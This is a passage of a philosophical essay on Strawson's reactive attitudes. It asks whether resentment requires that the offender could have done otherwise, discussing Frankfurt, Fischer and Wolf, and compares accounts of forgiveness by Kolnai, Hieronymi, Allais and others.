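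Pereboom thinks people can accept his conclusion without treating each other as objects to manage. He recommends hurt, disappointment and moral sadness in place of resentment. He also keeps a forward-looking kind of blame, in which people ask a wrongdoer to recognise what he did, change his ways and repair the relationship. The woman on the pavement could tell her friend that he had hurt her, ask him why he did it and stop relying on him, but she would give up the thought that he deserves to suffer for it.

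Whether this would leave her with something other than resentment depends on how we see people when we resent them. If we see them only as having disregarded us, then her resentment of the man fits, because determinism does not make it false that he knew she was waiting and preferred to sleep. That part of Strawson's first argument survives Prasad's objection. But if we also see them as deserving hostility simply because of what they did, Pereboom's argument challenges that further claim, and none of Strawson's three arguments refutes Pereboom's.

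Strawson ties the reactive attitudes to desert. He says that indignation goes with a readiness to accept the offender's suffering, and guilt with a readiness to accept punishment as one's due. Wallace's account of angry disapproval, which need not include a wish that the offender suffer, is easier to defend. On that account, determinism gives the woman no reason to withdraw her complaint, though it may give her a reason not to be pleased if he oversleeps and misses an interview of his own.

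## Whether resentment requires that the offender could have acted otherwise

One winter night, a woman is driving to see her father in hospital when her car slides into a ditch outside a farm. She asks the farmer to pull it out with his tractor. The tractor is in the yard, the job would take ten minutes, and he is only watching television, but he refuses. She resents him, and when she tells people about it later, she will probably say that he could easily have helped.

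If a woman resents a man for not helping her, her resentment seems out of place if he couldn't have helped. Incompatibilists draw on this thought when they argue that determinism would make all resentment inappropriate. Whether it supports their argument depends on what "could have helped" means.

### What Strawson wrote in 1962 and what he conceded later

In the 1962 lecture, the ability to do otherwise comes up only in pleas such as "He couldn't help it" and "They left him no alternative". Even there, Strawson describes someone who reluctantly had to cause an injury, for reasons that acceptably override his reluctance, and does not explain the pleas by a lack of alternatives. The hiker who trod on a man's hand to save a child fits this description, although she could have let the child fall.

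Strawson says more in "Freedom and Necessity", a chapter of his book *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992) that is almost identical to one he published in 1983. In a passage that De Mesel quotes, he reports a thesis of "the common moral consciousness", that reactive attitudes are appropriate only if the agent could have acted otherwise on that occasion. He does not dispute the thesis but asks what it means. In his view, "He could have acted otherwise" denies only that there were natural obstacles of certain kinds, not that there were any at all. In his example, saying that a man who withheld help could easily have helped may mean only that he did not lack the strength or the money.

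In his 1995 reply to Prasad, who had shown that determinism might count against resentment without supplying any of the usual pleas, Strawson grants the requirement outright. He concedes that an action is a proper subject for moral judgement only if the agent could have acted, and chosen to act, otherwise. De Mesel divides Strawson's explanation of this into six conditions:

- No overwhelming compulsion, external or internal, made the agent act as he did.
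- He had the material and mental resources to do otherwise.
- He had the opportunity.
- He knew what he was doing.
- He was aware of other possibilities.
- He chose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences.

The farmer meets all six conditions. Nobody threatened him, he had a working tractor and could drive it, and nothing blocked the yard. He knew that the woman was stranded and that he could help her, and he refused because he preferred to watch television. All of this can be true even if his refusal had causes that go back to before he was born. Strawson remarked that he was content if this made him a "mere compatibilist", like Hume.

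The 1995 concession is about moral judgement and does not mention resentment. The 1992 chapter covers the reactive attitudes, but in it Strawson is reporting what people generally hold. He probably accepted the requirement for resentment too, though he never says so as plainly.

De Mesel argues that the early and late positions fit together. Strawson wrote several of the later statements in reply to essays about the lecture, and he openly gave up the argument that Prasad had criticised. He would probably also have said so if he had changed his mind about anything else important. De Mesel also thinks that in 1962 Strawson could more or less assume that the ability to do otherwise mattered. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, which is partly a memoir of the debate, supports this. It recalls that students in the 1960s learned to define acting freely as doing something when one could have done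 otherwise. Philosophers disagreed about what the phrase meant, but few doubted its relevance until later in the decade.

De Mesel's main argument is that Strawson's six conditions are those under which an action can show any quality of will, whether good will, ill will or indifference. A man who is pushed shows none of these by falling, which is why compulsion matters to responsibility. On this reading, the lecture explains why the later list contains these conditions and not others. Determinism would be relevant only if it meant that nobody ever acts from ill will.

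This makes good sense of both periods, and it gives Strawson a reason for his compatibilist understanding of "could have done otherwise". But De Mesel acknowledges that in 1962 Strawson thought he did not have to explain how people could do otherwise if determinism is true, and that by 1995 he accepted that he did. De Mesel does not regard this as a major change, but it is a bigger one for readers who admired the lecture because it seemed to make that debate unnecessary.

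### Three meanings of "He could have helped"

The woman in the ditch might mean any of three things when she says that the farmer could have helped:

- He had the means and the opportunity to help.
- He would have helped if he had chosen to.
- He could have helped even with the whole past, up to the moment of his refusal, exactly as it was.

If she means that the farmer had the ability and the opportunity to help, she is right, though she would be wrong if his tractor had been in pieces. But equipment and opportunity are not quite enough. Suppose the farmer has been so terrified of the dark since a robbery that he cannot bring himself to step outside at night. He still has the tractor and the time, but he couldn't have helped, and once she understood this she would have no reason to resent him.

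The terrified farmer also shows what is wrong with the second meaning. He would have helped if he had chosen to, since his legs and his tractor worked. But he couldn't choose to, just as Danielle could not want to touch a blond dog. Strawson avoids this mistake by requiring that the agent could have chosen otherwise and by ruling out internal compulsion.

The third meaning is the only one that determinism rules out by definition, and an incompatibilist thinks that it is the one that matters.

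Strawson argues against this. Suppose a neighbour says of the farmer, "It simply wasn't in his nature to help." If blame required that the farmer could have helped with his whole past unchanged, the remark would be an excuse, because his past includes whatever gave him that nature. But Strawson doubts that anyone who heard the remark would withdraw their judgement. He thinks it would strengthen the judgement, and he is surely right about how most people would react. The woman would take the remark to mean that the farmer is always this unhelpful.

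Fear of the dark is also part of a man's nature, yet it does excuse him. The terrified farmer may want very much to help but be prevented by his fear, whereas the mean farmer has no goodwill toward the woman for his nature to obstruct. This suggests that we can test whether an obstacle excuses someone by asking whether it would also have stopped a person with proper regard for her. A broken tractor or uncontrollable terror would have stopped such a person, but meanness would not, because someone with proper regard for her would not be mean to her.

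An incompatibilist can answer that people don't mean the neighbour's remark literally. They say it about someone habitually selfish, and they assume he could have overcome the habit that night. If they believed helping was as impossible for him as flying, they might judge him differently.

The incompatibilist can also appeal to the farmer's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes Tom, who cannot control his anger when drunk. People still blame him for punching someone, because he could have avoided drinking. Perhaps they blame the farmer because they assume he made himself mean through earlier choices he could have avoided. If determinism is true, he could not have avoided those choices either, at least not given the same past.

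This account is reasonable for Tom but less convincing for the farmer. The woman has never met him before and does not know how he became mean, yet she resents him without first finding out. An offender's history sometimes matters, as it did for the readers whose anger wavered when they learned about Robert Harris's childhood. But people usually treat it as a reason to reconsider their resentment, and do not need evidence of avoidable choices before they resent someone.

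### The case for holding the whole past fixed

The main argument for incompatibilism here does not depend on how people talk. It is called the Consequence Argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with a man who steals another's lunch. Applied to the farmer, it runs as follows:

- If determinism is true, his refusal is a necessary consequence of the distant past and the laws of nature.
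- He has no power over the distant past or the laws of nature.
- So he had no power to avoid refusing.

If resentment is fitting only towards someone who could have avoided what he did, the woman's resentment is not fitting.

A compatibilist of Strawson's kind rejects the step to the conclusion. The farmer had no power to change the distant past, but it doesn't follow that he lacked the strength, equipment, opportunity or understanding he needed to help. On Strawson's account, he could have helped if he had all of these and nothing compelled him. The incompatibilist will say that this changes the subject, because a tractor is no use to a man if everything that has happened guarantees that he will not start it.

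Part of the disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed when asking what someone can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Keyne, who hands over his wallet to a mugger who has threatened to kill him. Keyne could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to keep the wallet, but in another sense he couldn't, because he was rational and valued his life far more than his money. Neither answer is mistaken, because they hold different facts fixed. Incompatibilists hold everything fixed, including the farmer's indifference to the woman. They need to explain why this is the right standard for resentment, since it counts the attitude she resents among the things that prevented the farmer from helping her.

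The incompatibilist's best explanation appeals to fairness. In David Widerker's version, we ask what the person should have done instead. Suppose a man coughs loudly during a lecture because a fly has flown into his mouth. If the speaker glares at him, he can ask what he should have done instead, and she has no good answer. But if the farmer asked the same question, the woman could answer that he should have put on his boots and started the tractor. He could have done so in every sense that people ordinarily check before giving such advice. He could reply only that, given the entire past, he was never going to. An incompatibilist thinks this reply is as good as the one about the fly, but most people would hear it as a second refusal.

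It would also be strange if people had to wait for physicists to settle whether determinism is true before they could resent a swindler or thank a neighbour for collecting their post. An incompatibilist can reply that people are right to ignore determinism in daily life, as they ignore many remote possibilities, but would take back their judgements if they considered it seriously. Even if people would do so, that would not by itself show that they were right to.

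The Consequence Argument remains a serious difficulty for the later Strawson, as De Mesel accepts. But Strawson's account explains why a broken tractor is an excuse and a mean character is not, whereas the incompatibilist's standard, applied strictly to the moment of refusal, would count both as excuses.

### Frankfurt's case against the requirement

Some philosophers avoid this dispute by denying that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise in any sense. Suppose the tractor's battery was flat and the farmer didn't know. He could not have pulled the car out, so she can't blame him for the hours she spent in the ditch. But he shut the door on her for the same reason as before, and her resentment of that is just as fitting.

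John Locke described a similar case in 1689. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and he stays willingly, not knowing that he can't leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such cases do not refute the requirement. Locke's man couldn't have left, but he could have decided to try. Similarly, the farmer could have agreed to help and gone out to the yard. A counterexample must involve a person who could not even have decided otherwise and is still responsible.

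The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tried to show that someone can be morally responsible for an action even if he couldn't have done otherwise. He calls the principle he rejects the principle of alternate possibilities. In his first example, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, yet acts entirely for his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, although the threat was irresistible.

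A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example so that Jones has no way out:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would prefer not to intervene.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell what Jones is going to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other.
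3. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide on it and perform it, for instance by manipulating his brain.
4. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and performs it, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have decided or acted otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. But he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed. Frankfurt explains that Black's presence made Jones's action unavoidable but did nothing to bring it about. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt thinks we have no reason to let a fact affect our judgement of Jones when it played no part in what he did.

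The same holds for resentment. Suppose Black wanted the woman to miss her visit to the hospital, and would have made the farmer refuse if he had been about to agree. If she found out, she would be furious with Black, but she would have no less reason to resent the farmer. He shut the door because he didn't care about her, and Black had nothing to do with that.

Frankfurt proposes a different principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He thinks that when people accept "I had to do it" as an excuse, they take the speaker to mean that he did not do what he really wanted to do. Strawson treated such pleas in much the same way in 1962. The farmer could not truthfully offer this excuse, even if Black had left him no alternative.

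### The dilemma about the sign

The main objection, pressed by Robert Kane, Widerker and others, is a dilemma about the sign that Black relies on. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something earlier determined his decision, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided the other way after Black saw the sign, so he had an alternative. Neither case gives us someone who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

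Pereboom answers with an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Joe is deciding whether to evade tax. Joe will decide against it only if a moral reason first strikes him with a certain force. Nothing determines whether this will happen, and even if it does, he may still decide to cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device in his brain that will make him choose to cheat if such a reason strikes him. None does, and he cheats without the device acting. Nothing determined Joe's decision, yet he could not have decided against cheating, because the moral reason he first needed would have triggered the device.

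This is a good answer to the dilemma, because Joe's decision needs no earlier sign that guarantees it. A critic can still say that Joe could have taken the moral reason more seriously, and that this was a sufficient alternative even though the device would then have taken over. Philosophers call such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". John Martin Fischer replies that they are too slight to explain why anyone is responsible. If Black or a device takes control, what follows is something that happens to the agent, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible. Joe's case is a little different, since taking a reason seriously is something he might have done himself. Philosophers still dispute such examples, which have become very elaborate.

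Even if Frankfurt is right, he has not shown that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Black never intervenes, but if determinism is true, earlier causes do produce people's decisions. Fischer noted in *Responsibility and Control* that Frankfurt disputes only that responsibility requires control, not that determinism takes it away. Pereboom agrees that responsibility does not require alternatives, but he still holds that determinism rules out deserved blame, as in his argument about Professor Plum.

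Frankfurt's example is also a problem for Strawson's 1995 concession. One of Strawson's conditions is that the agent had the opportunity to do otherwise, with no "evidently insuperable obstacles" in the way. Black is an insuperable obstacle, though hardly an evident one. If he counts as one, the farmer did not have the opportunity to help, and Strawson has to say that nobody can properly judge the farmer for refusing. This would be odd, since the refusal shows the same disregard whether or not Black is there.

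Strawson's 1998 reply to David Pears is easier to defend. As De Mesel notes, it requires only that the agent be aware of "what at least seemed to him other possibilities". The farmer knew nothing of Black, so it seemed to him that he could help, and he chose not to. If Strawson's conditions are meant to establish when an action can show ill will, they should require nothing more. The lack of a real alternative matters when it explains what someone did.

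### Fischer on two kinds of control

Drawing on Frankfurt's example, Fischer distinguishes in *Responsibility and Self Expression* between being in control of one's behaviour and having control *over* it. A person is in control of his behaviour if he directs what he actually does, whether or not he could have done anything else. Fischer calls this guidance control. Control over behaviour, which he calls regulative control, requires that more than one path be open to the person.

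Fischer and Mark Ravizza illustrate this with a learner driver, Sally, in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and her instructor lets her. If she had started to steer any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car to the right himself. Sally could not have made the car go any other way, but she guided it to the right, and if she did this to splash a pedestrian, the pedestrian can resent her for it.

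As Hieronymi (2011) summarises Fischer's view, guidance control requires that the action result from a process in the agent that is moderately responsive to reasons and appropriately his own. The farmer's refusal meets both conditions if his thinking would have responded to some strong reason to go out, such as an offer of two hundred pounds or the sight of his own daughter in the car. The hiker's fall onto a man's hand does not meet them, because it resulted from someone's shove and not from her thinking. Fischer holds that determinism leaves guidance control intact, but suspects that it takes away regulative control.

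In 2014 Fischer applied this distinction to his objection that determinism might make "He couldn't help it" true of everyone. If that plea excuses a person because he was unable to do otherwise, Strawson's own list of pleas again raises the old questions of whether determinism removes this ability and whether responsibility requires it. Fischer therefore calls Strawson's argument "at best, incomplete". He thinks we can complete it by reading these pleas as denials of guidance control. Determinism would not then make them true of everyone.

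The criticism of the lecture is fair, and Strawson's later statements amount to accepting it, but he completes the argument differently. De Mesel contrasts Fischer, who is willing to give up the ability to do otherwise and keep responsibility, with Strawson, who thinks a compatibilist can keep both. Fischer's position is safer, because it would hold even if the Consequence Argument were sound. Strawson's is closer to what people say, since the woman complains that the farmer could have helped her, not that his refusal came from a process that was responsive to reasons.

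Fischer's and Strawson's requirements for the farmer differ less than this suggests. Fischer asks whether the farmer's thinking would have responded to different reasons, and Strawson asks whether he had the resources, knowledge and freedom from compulsion to act differently. The terrified farmer fails both tests if no reason would have got him out of the house. Neither philosopher requires that the farmer could have helped if everything in the past had been the same.

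### Wolf on praise and blame

Suppose the driver walks on to the next farm, where an old woman gets out of bed and tows the car out of the ditch. When the driver thanks her, she says, "I couldn't have left you there." This may be literally true, because the old woman's character may have made it impossible for her to go back to bed, but the driver would be no less grateful.

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Susan Wolf (1980) holds that the ability to do otherwise matters for blame but not for praise. A person who does the right thing for the right reasons has the freedom that responsibility requires even if something determined her to do it, but a person who does wrong has that freedom only if nothing determined him to do it, so that he could have done otherwise.

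The principle that "ought" implies "can" partly supports this asymmetry. If the farmer is to blame for refusing, he ought to have helped, and if he ought to have helped, he must have been able to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar argument for praise is harder to construct. The old woman did what she ought to have done, but this doesn't show whether she could have done anything else. *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry* (Mayr 2019) defends a restricted version of the asymmetry on a different ground, arguing that moral norms can forbid people to treat certain actions as options at all. If the old woman had weighed leaving the driver in the snow against losing sleep, she would have been treating refusal as an option, and the driver might have felt less grateful.

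On Wolf's view, gratitude would still be appropriate if determinism were true, but resentment would not. This would separate what Strawson calls "a usefully opposed pair". Of the two farmers, the driver could credit the old woman with her kindness but could not hold the man's meanness against him, even though the character of each made only one response possible that night.

There is a good reason to treat resentment and gratitude differently: resentment involves a demand for regard, and it seems unfair to demand from someone what he cannot give, whereas gratitude can respond to goodwill that nobody demanded. Strawson could therefore accept that resentment depends on the offender's abilities in a way that gratitude does not. But this leaves open which sense of "can" the demand requires. If it is enough that the farmer had a tractor, ten free minutes and an understanding of why the woman needed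 him, he could meet the demand, and determinism does not make her resentment unfair. Wolf's conclusion about determinism follows only if the demand requires that he could have helped with the whole past unchanged, and compatibilists deny that it requires this.

Whether someone could have acted otherwise can matter to gratitude too. Suppose the old woman has a compulsion to tow any vehicle she sees, and would have towed an empty car just as urgently. She couldn't have left the driver there, but the driver now has little to be grateful for beyond her own luck in passing that house, because the compulsion would have sent the old woman out whether or not she cared about anyone. If kindness is what makes it impossible for her to go back to bed, her inability shows goodwill. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would not have been satisfied even then. When people said that the Roman statesman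 Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, Reid objected that this praised Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. But the driver is thanking the old woman for caring that a stranger was stuck in the snow, not for having made her own character.

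## What forgiveness is and what it presupposes

Suppose the man who promised to drive his friend to her interview but stayed in bed comes to her door that evening and says, "I was selfish, and I'm ashamed of it. Will you forgive me?"

Strawson called forgiveness "a rather unfashionable subject" and gave it only a few lines. On his account, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that his action displayed an attitude that others might properly resent, and he repudiates that attitude for the future. The person who forgives him accepts the repudiation and forswears her resentment.

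The request needs both parts. If the man said that his alarm hadn't gone off, he would be offering an excuse. If he said, "I was selfish, and I'll probably do it again next time I'm tired," he would be admitting the attitude without repudiating it. Strawson allows the repudiation to cover only "the immediate future", so the man need not promise that he will never let anyone down again.

The word "forswear" suggests a decision, but people cannot stop feeling something just by deciding to. The woman might say "I forgive you" on the doorstep, mean it, and still lie awake furious. For this reason, Jaffro's *Forgiveness and Weak Agency* treats forgiveness as a process. The first step is a commitment to forgive, which is under the forgiver's control and changes the situation for both people, but can change her feelings only indirectly. On this view, the woman has begun to forgive him, and she can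 keep her commitment by not going over the grievance or using it against him in their next quarrel.

### Forgiveness and responsibility

She can forgive him only if she thinks he did something she could properly resent. This is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* observes, it can be offensive to forgive someone who has done nothing wrong. If he had missed the interview because he was unconscious in hospital, and she later told him that she forgave him, he would take it as an accusation. Many philosophers therefore hold that only a blameworthy person can be forgiven. A few make an exception for someone in a moral dilemma who could not avoid wronging somebody.

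Strawson accordingly says that the objective attitude excludes forgiveness as well as resentment. The daughter who doesn't resent a slap from her father, who has dementia, hasn't forgiven it either, because she has no complaint to give up. The woman could also stop resenting her friend by seeing him as something to plan around. Lucy Allais, in *Freedom and Forgiveness*, compares this view with finding out that a clock is unreliable. The clock's owner has a reason to stop relying on it but nothing to forgive. If the woman saw her friend this way, she would calmly book taxis, and her calm might hurt him more than her anger.

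Philosophers also disagree about who can forgive the man. Jeffrie Murphy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says it would be "ludicrous" for him to claim that he had forgiven Hitler for what he did to the Jews. Similarly, the woman's flatmate may be indignant at what the man did, but it isn't hers to forgive. If the woman had arranged to collect her brother on the way, and he was left standing in the rain, he would have something of his own to forgive. Some philosophers think outsiders can forgive too. Garrard and McNaughton, in *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness*, point out that even if only the victim can resent a wrongdoer, anyone can hate him, so an outsider also has a hostile feeling to overcome.

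### Seven ways to stop resenting him

In the first three rows of this table, the woman learns something about why her friend didn't come. In the others, she still believes he chose to stay in bed.

| Response | What she learns or thinks | Does she still hold that he wronged her? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying | He was rushing a neighbour with a heart attack to hospital. | No, because he did the right thing. |
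| Excusing | He was lying unconscious. | No, because he showed her no disregard. |
| Exempting | He was in the middle of a psychotic breakdown. | Not in a way she can hold against him, because he could not understand what he owed her. |
| Condoning | "People let each other down all the time. It doesn't matter." | No, or not enough to object. |
| Forgetting | She has a better job now and never thinks about that morning. | She would if anyone reminded her. |
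| Letting go for her own peace of mind | "This anger is ruining my sleep, so I'm going to stop thinking about him." | Yes, and her view of him is unchanged. |
| Forgiving | "You let me down badly, but I won't hold it against you." | Yes, but she no longer views him with resentment. |

Condoning is harder to separate from forgiving than the table suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Griswold's 2007 book on forgiveness distinguishes two ways of condoning a wrong. A person may not disapprove of it, or may disapprove but look the other way. The woman would be condoning in the second sense if she thought her friend had behaved badly but said nothing because she needed a lift on Friday. She would be putting up with what he did, whereas someone who forgives him is prepared to blame him but forgoes doing so.

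Letting go of anger for peace of mind can also look like forgiveness, because the anger stops. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, imagines someone who takes a pill to get rid of her resentment. This would not be forgiveness, because she would have removed a feeling without changing her view of anything. Allais adds that a person can lose her anger because she regards the offender as beneath contempt, which is not what he wanted when he asked her to forgive him. Garrard and McNaughton therefore require some goodwill towards him as well. At the least, a forgiver must be willing to tell him that she has forgiven him, where this is possible and appropriate, and must not spurn his attempts to make amends.

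A wish for peace of mind can still be a motive for forgiving. If the woman's sleepless nights lead her to think again about her friend and stop holding the morning against him, she has forgiven him.

Garrard and McNaughton argue that a person can forgive someone for crashing her car and still expect him to pay for the repair. She gives up her complaint that he wronged her but keeps her claim to compensation for the damage. They also think that she can forgive someone and still punish him, since reducing a punishment is mercy rather than forgiveness. Forgiveness does not require the forgiver to resume the relationship either. A woman who forgives a violent husband still has good reason not to go back to him.

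Whether forgiveness requires trust is a harder question. Hieronymi thinks a victim can accept that an apology is sincere, and forgive, without trusting the offender not to do the same thing again. Allais says that someone who hears "I've stopped feeling angry, but I don't trust you and will never think of you in the same way" won't feel forgiven. Each seems right about a different kind of distrust. The woman can forgive her friend and still doubt that he will get up in time. But if she distrusts him because she still sees him as someone who doesn't care about her, she hasn't finished forgiving him.

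### Kolnai's puzzle

"Forgiveness", an essay by the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, appeared a few months after his death in 1973. According to *Imperative Values of a Logical Forgiveness*, Kolnai mainly asked whether forgiveness is logically possible.

Suppose first that the man isn't sorry and tells his friend that she should have taken the bus. The wrong still stands, so by forgiving him she seems to accept it. Kolnai thinks she would even be confirming it. Now suppose that he is ashamed, apologises and makes whatever amends he can. He has given up the attitude that she resented, so she seems to have nothing left to forgive. Kolnai says that forgiveness has then "lost its raison d'être" (quoted in *Forgiving the Unrepentant*). He sums up the difficulty by saying that forgiveness seems to be either "unjustified or pointless" (quoted in Ford, *The Problem of Forgiveness*).

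The reasoning in the second half of the puzzle is too hasty. Repentance changes what the man is like in the evening, but it doesn't change what he did in the morning, which is what she resents him for. *The Paradox of Forgiveness* (2009) notes that Kolnai himself looked for a solution in repentance. Hieronymi reports that Kolnai also appealed to the "permanence of guilt", the idea that an offender cannot absolve himself.

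### Hieronymi on apology

Hieronymi wants to explain how the woman can forgive while keeping three judgements: that her friend did her a serious wrong, that he can be expected not to do such things and is worth being upset by, and that she ought not to be treated this way. People often try to forgive by giving up one of these. They give up the first when they think "These things happen", the second when they think "You can't expect any better of him", and the third when they think "Who am I to be angry, when I've let people down too?" Any of these thoughts might end the woman's anger, but she would have to compromise something she has good reason to believe.

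The three judgements also make her resentment reasonable, so it is hard to see how she could keep them and stop resenting him. Hieronymi answers that resentment depends on a fourth judgement, which normally follows from the other three. An action shows what the person doing it thinks is important. By staying in bed, the man in effect claimed that it is acceptable to treat his friend like this. That claim remains a threat until something marks what he did as wrong, and her resentment is a protest against it. When he apologises, he withdraws the claim, so she no longer has a reason to protest, although the first three judgements are still true.

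Hieronymi uses a marriage to explain how an apology in the evening could affect what happened in the morning, odd as that may seem. If a husband leaves his wife, his wedding vows will probably come to mean something different to her, even if she still believes he was sincere when he made them.

She also explains what forgiveness adds once the offender has repented. The meaning of what he did does not depend only on him, so he cannot cancel it by himself. By accepting his apology, the woman helps to make his change of heart count. Someone also has to bear the loss the wrong caused. If another candidate got the job, an apology will not bring it back. When she forgives him, she agrees to live with the loss without further protest or demands for retribution.

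This account explains why sympathy is not enough for forgiveness. Hieronymi describes a wife whose unfaithful husband won't admit that he did anything wrong. The wife understands his motives and is sorry to see him making himself miserable, but she is still angry, partly because she cares about him. Hieronymi says the wife is ready to forgive but cannot yet do so without seeming to give up on him, on herself or on the judgment that what he did was wrong.

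One difficulty is that Hieronymi herself lists punishment and condemnation, as well as apology, among the things that can mark an action as wrong. Suppose the man refuses to apologise, but everyone he knows tells him that he behaved disgracefully. Many people have now opposed his claim, so the woman's protest should be less necessary. Yet she may reasonably resent him as much as before, because he still doesn't care. Hieronymi can reply that his claim still has force as long as he stands by it, since respecting him involves minding what he thinks. This is a good reply, but it makes his attitude towards her matter more than the public meaning of what he did, which brings the account closer to Strawson's.

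Hieronymi also seems to leave the woman too little choice. If a sincere apology removes the basis of her resentment, she is mistaken to keep feeling it. Hieronymi calls such resentment "mere vindictiveness", but most people think that the victim may give or withhold forgiveness, at least for a while. A partial answer is that forgiving requires the woman to bear a loss that the man caused. He can ask his friend to recognise that he has changed, but he is in no position to insist that she bear that loss.

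O'Hagan's *Inarticulate Forgiveness* (2019) challenges the requirement that a change of judgement explain the loss of resentment. For example, a victim's resentment may fade as she reflects on the offender's terrible childhood. Hieronymi would say that she has only managed her feelings unless she can now see why her protest is no longer needed. But Hieronymi accepts that people can forgive without being able to explain why, so it is hard for an observer to tell whether the victim has forgiven the offender or only managed her feelings.

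### Allais on seeing the person differently

Allais holds that the woman can give up her resentment while it is still appropriate. On her account, to forgive someone is to stop having the retributive reactive attitudes towards him that his wrongdoing supports. The woman still judges that her friend was responsible and that he treated her badly, but she no longer sees him in the light of what he did that morning.

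This is possible, Allais argues, because resentment is a feeling and not just a belief. If the woman has good evidence that her friend was awake and ignored her, she can't reasonably believe he was unconscious. The same evidence entitles her to resent him but does not oblige her to. Allais compares an optimist with a pessimist, who may know the same facts without either being mistaken. Someone who forgives sees the offender as better than his action suggests, and so gives him more than he is owed.

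Kolnai's puzzle then loses much of its force. The woman does not condone what her friend did, because her judgment of it hasn't changed. She also has something to forgive after he repents, because resentment would still be an appropriate response to what he did.

Allais raises the main objection herself. A climber can judge that a ledge is dangerous without fearing it, but it is harder to see how the woman could judge that her friend's action reflects badly on him without thinking worse of him. If she does think worse of him, she doesn't seem to have forgiven him, and if she doesn't, she seems to be ignoring something true.

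Allais replies that a person is more than the beliefs and desires that led to an action. The woman can see her friend as still able to choose what to value, in a way his past choices do not settle. Allais develops this idea using Immanuel Kant's view that seeing people as free is compatible with everything science can discover about them. She admits that Strawson did not think of his own strategy as Kantian.

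Her reply explains why the woman can hope for better from her friend, but the action she resents is in the past, and it is still his even if he could choose differently tomorrow. A simpler reply is that people can always choose, to some extent, how much weight to give one part of what they know about someone. The woman has known her friend for ten years, and he once sat up with her for three nights when she was ill. She can remember exactly what he did on the morning of her interview and stop treating it as the thing that shows what she means to him.

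*The Slate does not need Wiping* criticises an earlier (2008) version of Allais's account as too rigid, and questions whether emotional neutrality should be the ideal. The woman may have forgiven even if she feels a flash of anger whenever she passes the office where she might have worked. This objection is less serious if forgiving is the kind of process Jaffro describes.

Hieronymi's account better explains why an apology matters so much, and Allais's better explains why forgiveness still feels like a gift after one. They can be partly combined. An apology gives the woman a good reason to forgive, because it shows that her friend no longer stands by what he did, but she would not be making a mistake if she went on resenting him for a while.

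### Whether forgiveness must wait for repentance

Conditional accounts say that a victim can forgive, or should forgive, only after the offender has repented. Griswold takes the first, stronger view. Allais quotes him as saying that forgiveness is "impossible or premature" while resentment is still warranted. Brookes, in *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness*, requires genuine remorse, a sincere apology and, where appropriate, amends and better behaviour. He allows that someone may respond admirably to an offender who hasn't apologised, but he would not call the response forgiveness.

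In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Murphy appeals to self-respect, arguing that someone who forgives too readily may not take her own rights seriously. If she matters as much as anyone else, then when she doesn't resent an injury to herself, she fails to care about something of moral value. Richard Swinburne, whom Garrard and McNaughton also quote, adds that it is bad to treat a serious wrong as if it had never happened when the wrongdoer has done nothing to atone for it. He thinks this fails to take the wrongdoer seriously as well.

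Garrard and McNaughton begin their defence of unconditional forgiveness with Gordon Wilson. In 1987 a bomb exploded at a Remembrance Day ceremony in Enniskillen, Northern Ireland. Wilson lay in the rubble holding the hand of his daughter Marie as she was dying. He later said that he forgave the bombers at that moment, without waiting to find out whether they were sorry.

They argue that critics of such forgiveness misunderstand what it involves. Wilson could forgive the bombers without pretending that nothing had happened, and he could still condemn the bombing, resist further violence and want the courts to punish them. On their account, forgiving means no longer insisting on an apology or penance, though the forgiver can still hope, for the offender's sake, that he will repent. They base the case for forgiving on human solidarity, and think that forgiving a serious wrong is usually admirable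 but not a duty.

This is a good answer to Swinburne and to much of what Murphy says. A woman who forgives her husband's insults every week because she thinks she deserves nothing better does lack self-respect, but her reason for forgiving shows this, not the absence of an apology. Wilson gave no sign of thinking that the bombers were entitled to kill his daughter. Garrard and McNaughton are less convincing when they say that insisting on an apology means wanting the wrongdoer to humble himself. The woman whose friend stayed in bed may insist on an apology only because she wants to know that he understands what he did.

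Strawson's description seems to support the conditional side, since a forgiver can't accept a repudiation that nobody has offered. But he is describing a case where one person asks for forgiveness and the other grants it, and he doesn't say that people can forgive only when asked.

The dispute matters most when the wrongdoer can no longer repent. If the man dies in an accident a week later without having apologised, his friend's resentment seems, on Griswold's view, to stay warranted, so she can't forgive him. Hieronymi recognises that if forgiveness always requires an apology, a victim may remain trapped in justified anger because the wrongdoer died without giving one. She leaves open whether such a victim should stay angry without letting the anger consume her, or whether she can forgive if other people support her. If the man's sister tells the woman, "It was a rotten thing to do, and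 you deserved better," someone has answered his claim, and the woman may be able to stop protesting without giving up any of her three judgements.

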